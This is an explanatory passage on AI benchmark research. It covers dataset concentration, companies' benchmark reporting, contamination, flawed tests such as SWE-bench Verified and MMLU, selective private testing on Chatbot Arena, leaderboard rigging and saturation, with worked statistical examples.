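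The case for a self-fulfilling prophecy therefore depends on what happened after 2013, and the evidence about that period is thin. Koch and Peterson do not compare how long older methods lasted in branches of AI with and without a prominent benchmark, which would be a useful test. Several people they interviewed thought the field had become stuck on building larger models, and the AI researcher François Chollet told them that returns had been diminishing for years. Models have improved enormously since then, which supports the rival explanation. The pursuit of records also did not prevent new designs. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

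### Counting datasets in research papers

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) had earlier counted the datasets that researchers use. They took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that Facebook researchers had created and anyone could add to. They studied the years 2015 to 2020 and grouped the papers by task, such as face recognition or machine translation. Their main analysis covers 133 of the larger task communities, with 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets.

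They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when a community uses all its datasets equally often and approaches 1 when a single dataset gets almost all the use. If *x*ᵢ is the number of times papers use dataset *i*, *n* is the number of datasets and *x̄* is the average number of uses, then

*G* = ΣᵢΣⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Suppose a community uses four datasets 60, 25, 10 and 5 times. The six pairs of datasets differ by 35, 50, 55, 15, 20 and 5 uses, which add up to 180. The formula counts every pair in both directions, so the top of the fraction is 360. The average is 25 uses, so the bottom is 2 × 16 × 25, or 800, and *G* is 0.45. With four datasets, *G* could not exceed 0.75 even if one dataset got all the use. Koch and colleagues correct for this by multiplying *G* by *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 4/3 here and gives 0.60.

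By 2020 the median task community also had a corrected coefficient of 0.60. Using a statistical model that adjusted for each community's size and age and for lasting differences between tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. This is a noticeable but not dramatic shift. In the example, it is about the change from using the four datasets 51, 28, 14 and 7 times to using them 60, 25, 10 and 5 times.

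The coefficient can rise without anyone giving up a dataset, so a rise does not necessarily mean concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets", as Koch and colleagues describe the trend. If a community uses four datasets 25 times each, the coefficient is 0. If somebody then publishes four new datasets and researchers try each of them once, the corrected coefficient rises to 0.53, although people use the original four as often as before. Koch and colleagues also found the trend with a measure based on entropy, but that measure has the same weakness.

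New datasets that few researchers use may explain some of the rise. In the median community, 62.5% of the distinct datasets were made for the community's own task, but datasets borrowed from other tasks accounted for 57.8% of use. Researchers were creating suitable datasets but often testing on better-known ones. Only 7.49% of image generation papers used a dataset designed for that task. Borrowing is not always a mistake, because researchers sometimes adapt old data by adding new labels.

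Researchers working on language borrowed much less than those in computer vision, with a median of 27.4% against 71.9%. Concentration also rose more slowly in language tasks, but this finding is less certain because the trend in those tasks changed direction in some versions of the model. The difference from other tasks was also no longer statistically significant when the team included all 269 main tasks. The overall rise in concentration held up in these checks for all but the smallest tasks.

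Twelve institutions introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all dataset use. Koch and colleagues suggest that this is a Matthew effect, in which successful datasets bring their makers prestige that helps their next dataset succeed. They also mention that large datasets are expensive and may require medical records or driving data that few institutions have, and the count cannot distinguish this cause from the first.

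Papers With Code covered only 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences, but those papers received 89.3% of the citations, so the missing ones were mostly rarely cited. The count is therefore fairly good evidence of where researchers directed their testing. It is only indirect evidence that resources moved, because it does not include money, staff or computing time. It also does not show whether authors chose a popular dataset for its quality or because they expected reviewers to ask for it.

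Later counts differ on how much researchers rely on established benchmarks. *AgentExpt* (2025) drew on 108,825 papers and found that researchers still relied heavily on established datasets and methods for comparison. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that the use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, while new benchmark papers multiplied. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 143 papers on AI models for geographic data, such as satellite images, and found that 35% used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

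### Counting benchmarks in company announcements

The benchmarks in company announcements are even more scattered. Baack and colleagues recorded the benchmarks that 11 model builders, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, highlighted in announcing 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one builder's announcements.

The most popular test was AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. GPQA Diamond and the programming test LiveCodeBench came next. The fifteenth most popular test appeared in only 16.0%. Someone comparing two companies' models may therefore find few tests for which both companies reported scores.

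Builders also disagreed about what the same test measures. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI listed it first under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Some of this is harmless, since programming does involve reasoning, but relabeling a test also lets a company fit an old score to whatever it currently wants to advertise. Commensuration seems weaker here than among the law schools, where everyone at least had to argue about the same number.

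Companies write many of the tests themselves. Across all the highlighted benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Baack and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards industry, which is plausible, but they looked only at tests that companies were still highlighting in 2025. This leaves out older tests, academic or corporate, that had dropped out of use, so the comparison does not show who wrote most benchmarks in earlier years. It is more telling that builders had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results.

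Companies, like the deans, kept using a measure despite doubts about it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the mentions of the test that Baack and colleagues found came after that report. That share is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test had come out only that year and its use was likely to grow anyway.

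### Why the two counts do not show a reversal

Koch and colleagues studied research papers and Baack and colleagues studied advertising, so their counts cannot establish that researchers gathered around a few datasets until 2020 and then scattered, though together they seem to show this. Researchers have to satisfy reviewers, who may expect a familiar test, while a company can leave any test it likes out of its advertising. A paper on face recognition also needs only datasets of faces, whereas the announcement of a general-purpose model may cover mathematics, programming, images and several languages. Baack and colleagues also have data for only one year, so they cannot say whether announcements used to be more uniform.

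The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same data. Suppose each of ten companies reports results on the same two popular tests and on one test of its own. Ten of the twelve tests, or 83%, have only one user, which looks like fragmentation. But the two popular tests account for 20 of the 30 results, and the corrected Gini coefficient is 0.55, close to the median that Koch and colleagues found in 2020.

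The announcements provide some evidence of redefined work. Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, so reporting scores is now a normal part of launching a model. Builders also made 36 benchmarks that they then used on their own models. These suggest that builders moved resources, since employees had to spend time writing them, but Baack and colleagues do not know how much time or what those employees would have done otherwise.

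Neither count shows how companies make decisions. A company might train a model with a particular test in mind, run hundreds of tests and publish only the flattering results, or ignore benchmarks until its marketing staff need scores to publish. The announcement could look the same in each case. Koch and Peterson's interviews come closer, because some interviewees worked at Apple, Google and Microsoft. A senior scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was the easiest path, since it guaranteed some improvement in scores while a new idea might fail. But predictable improvement would appeal to a company even without public leaderboards. To show that a benchmark changed spending, researchers would need budgets or internal plans from before and after the benchmark became prominent.

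## Tests of whether benchmark scores can be trusted

To find out whether benchmark scores are right, researchers have to retest the models, usually on questions the models have not seen before. They cannot tell from how often a benchmark is used.

### Why a score can rise

A new language model may score higher than its predecessor on a set of maths problems for several reasons. It may be better at maths. Its builders may have trained it on many problems of the same kind, so that it is used to the format and the usual tricks. Or its training data may have included the test questions, which is called contamination, and the model may remember the answers.

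Memorised answers raise a score by less than one might expect. Imagine a test of 100 questions on which a model can solve 60%, and suppose that ten questions of average difficulty leaked. The model gets all ten right, but it would have solved six of them anyway. It also solves 54 of the other 90, so it scores 64%. If *p* is the share of questions the model can solve and *c* is the share that leaked, the score is

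*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

For a model that can solve 90% of the questions, the same leak adds only one point. But leads between top models are often that small, so a minor leak could change which model ranks first. Outsiders can seldom correct for this because they would need to know *c*, and the leading companies keep their training data secret.

Memorised answers raise a model's score without improving the ability being tested, much as gaming did at the law schools. But if the answers got into the training data because a company copied much of the web, nobody was reacting to the benchmark. It is gaming if somebody added the answers, or knowingly left them in, to raise the score. Training a model for the kind of task a benchmark uses is harder to classify, much like the law schools' merit scholarships, because the model does get better at that task.

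### Old models, new questions

Ben Recht, who had compared deep learning to alchemy in 2017, tested image recognition models with his colleagues in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built a new test set by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed, and the better models' leads over the weaker ones grew slightly. This was evidence against the idea that years of competition had merely fitted models to the old photographs, since the latest record holders should then have lost the most accuracy. Recht and his colleagues concluded that accuracy had probably fallen because the new photographs were a little harder.

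Zhang and colleagues (2024) did much the same for GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote about a thousand new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on these. Scores tended to fall more for the models most likely to reproduce the old problems, which suggests they had partly memorised them. The leading models of the time scored only slightly lower.

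A model that has practised grade-school problems will also do well on new ones, so new questions cannot reveal whether a model was trained for that kind of task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) therefore gave every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. Newer models had outscored older ones trained with similar computing power, but most of that advantage disappeared after the extra training.

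The newer models' scores were still accurate, since anyone who gave them such problems would have got better answers. Whether practising on them was gaming depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Practice improves the relevant skill if GSM8K is a test of grade-school maths, but much of the gain is irrelevant if a company presents the score as evidence of general reasoning.

### When rankings outlast scores

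Moritz Hardt argues in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He writes that accuracy figures seldom carry over from one dataset to another, but the order of the models often does. For example, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy pictures from the web, to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

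This is a good reply to the charge that competition had made ImageNet worthless. It is less reassuring about language models, and Hardt does not claim otherwise. The ImageNot models all learned from the same data, whereas companies train language models on different and mostly unknown data, so a weaker model may win because its training prepared it better for the test. Language benchmarks also tend to combine many tasks, and on some popular benchmarks of this kind, adding a few weak models can change the ranking of the top models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports Hardt's view that benchmarks are broken but fixable.

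### Why OpenAI dropped a coding test

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had published in August 2024. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. Each is a bug report or request that a human programmer has already dealt with. The model receives the report or request and the code from before the programmer's change, and has to write its own change that passes tests it cannot see.

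*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review that OpenAI carried out to find out why the best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions because they lacked a detail that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for fixes to bugs that the description did not mention.

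These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of the error rate that is well below this, at 5–10%. If no honest solution could pass the faulty tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Scores would then have risen more slowly near 81% even if the models were still improving quickly.

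OpenAI also found contamination when it had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns per problem. Each could reproduce the human programmer's fix or specific wording from the report for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so in one case when given only the problem's reference number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

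The audit establishes that contamination occurred, but it does not count the problems each model remembered, so the resulting gain in scores cannot be calculated. OpenAI has more specific evidence that memory helped. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description had left out. It also identified approximately which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

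The scores could have become misleading without anyone gaming the benchmark, because the problems came from popular public code that companies use for training anyway, and knowing a project's history is useful to a programmer. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

A score can rise even when the model stays the same. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software that models use to work on SWE-bench Verified and changed how much text they could process. When it re-tested key models, their results improved significantly. Spending more on computing can also raise a score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. This is a clear example of resources moving towards a benchmark, though it isn't gaming, because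 the model did solve the puzzles it got credit for.

Faulty questions are common in other benchmarks too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in its latest reviews Epoch rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and had too little information to judge another four. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a study that ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. The study found 63 wrong official answers, and in 61 of the cases it resolved, the models' shared answer was correct. Models reciting the official answers would have repeated the mistakes, so the models evidently were not doing that in these cases, though they may have memorised answers to other questions.

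### Publishing the best of many private tests

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, has no answer key to memorise. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into ratings. A lead of 100 points means visitors should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

Repeated testing can still raise a rating. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues examined data on about two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published a rating only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March of that year. The team found no private tests by academic laboratories.

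Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a true rating of 1,200. The votes are a sample, so each measured rating has a standard error of, say, 10 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the highest measured rating will be about 1,215 on average. With 27 versions, it will be about 1,220. If the company publishes only the highest rating, it is plainly gaming the benchmark, because that version is no better than the others.

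Many of the team worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, objects that these ratings are within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company that picks the highest of several ratings benefits from luck within that margin.

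The two sides also disagree about the size of the bonus. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent estimates from simulations, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators reply that the result depends entirely on how widely the simulated ratings vary, which the team had to choose. Their own simulation, based on real votes, produced a bonus of about 11 points with 50 versions and 3,000 votes.

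The operators' figure is consistent with the worked example. The best of 50 draws is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so a bonus of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points. More votes mean a smaller error and a smaller bonus. A gain of 100 points is much too large to be luck alone. The bonus also shrinks after release, so if the chosen version received 3,000 votes in testing and another 3,000 afterwards, an 11-point bonus would fall by about half. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

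The operators have a stronger argument when the versions really differ. Cohere also entered two different versions of a larger model, and their ratings were 38 points apart. If most of that gap was real, releasing the better version gave users a better model, at least by the standards of the people who vote. LMArena adds that any company may test as many versions as its system can handle. The operators also say that they publish a rating only for the released model, but the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this does not address selection, because the company can see all the ratings before deciding which version to release.

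Private testing also gives companies visitors' requests to train on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment that raised the share of Arena data in a model's additional training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test of similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain on the Arena may be quite different. The experiment shows what companies could do with the data but does not establish that any company did it.

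### How much cheating a ranking can withstand

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) ask how many tasks a company would have to train on for its model to rank first. They treat a benchmark with many tasks as an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates, so training on a task's questions is like bribing a voter.

How many tasks a company must improve on to make up a deficit depends on how the benchmark combines the results. Under a plain average, a model that goes from 50% to 100% on one of MMLU's 57 subjects gains about 0.9 points overall, so 16 such subjects would make up a deficit of 14 points. The mean win rate instead averages, across tasks, the share of rival models that a model matches or beats. A huge lead on one task then counts no more than a narrow one, so the company has to win on many more tasks.

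Gordienko and colleagues calculated the minimum number of MMLU subjects that each of 22 models would have to train on to take first place. The median was 16 subjects (28%) when models were ranked by plain averages and 44.5 (78%) when they were ranked by mean win rates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the medians were 13 and 22 tasks, respectively. Models near the top need to train on fewer subjects, and with plain averages 14% of the MMLU models could have taken first place by training on five or fewer.

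These figures assume that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on it without lowering its scores on others, so real cheating would usually take more work. They measure how vulnerable a ranking is to cheating, not whether anyone has cheated. A model's rank by mean win rate can also change when someone adds or removes another model. Partly for this reason, the HELM benchmark suite, which originally used mean win rates, switched to average scores for HELM Capabilities in 2025.

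### When the top scores bunch together

Even an honest benchmark stops being useful for ranking if all the best models get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this saturation in 60 language benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE, and *S* = exp(−*R*²)

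The index *S* is 1 when the five scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. It was at least 0.7, which the team counts as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

That count depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root. If the best model scores 92% on 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%, this method treats the 400 questions as 20 and gives an index of 0.95, or very high saturation. The usual formula gives 0.38, which is moderate. Switching to the usual formula left just 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks overall changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

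The index also does not measure whether scores are high. Five models that all score about 20% would get a high index value, although the test is far from solved. Akhtar and colleagues define this as stagnation, but acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. The link with size is partly built into the index, because a smaller test has a larger standard error. Older benchmarks may be more saturated because companies train for familiar tests or because models have had more time to improve. Benchmarks with hidden questions did not take longer to saturate, although they should have if leaked answers were the main cause. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden questions, far too few to settle the matter.

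### FrontierMath and the speed of progress

FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, shows why rapid saturation does not by itself prove gaming. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), who had been more optimistic than most, recalls forecasting that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

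A forecast can fail because the forecaster misjudged the pace of progress. Todd thinks he gave too much weight to a return to the slower trend of earlier years. He also failed to appreciate that going from 10% to 20% can take no more progress than going from 2% to 4% on the kind of curve these scores follow. Forecasters in a survey reviewed by Epoch AI did better. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

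The test also changed. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Judging by the dates, Todd's 40% comes from the old version and his 94% from the new one. If a third of the old problems were impossible to get right, a score of 40% meant solving about 60% of the sound ones, and the true rise would be from about 60% to 94%, which is still very large.

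The problems are unpublished, which makes accidental contamination less likely. OpenAI supports the project, so it is reasonable to ask who has seen the problems, but the scores alone are not evidence that any company trained on them.

Results on other problems suggest that most of the gain is real. In October 2026 First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours each, with no human help. Thirty experts graded the anonymous answers. The best system solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. First Proof released the full record, including the human solutions, only after testing ended. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, but models that had only memorised FrontierMath would not have done so well. Epoch's newer test avoids leaked answers altogether because it consists of 68 problems that nobody had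 solved as of August 2026 (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*).

Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download, did much worse on First Proof. Every answer from the system built on it contained major errors, and reviewers considered the system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. Epoch had put open-weight models only about four months behind on general benchmarks. Training for popular benchmarks could explain why the gap looks smaller there, but so could a real weakness in research mathematics, which most general benchmarks hardly test. One system's results on ten problems cannot show which explanation is right.
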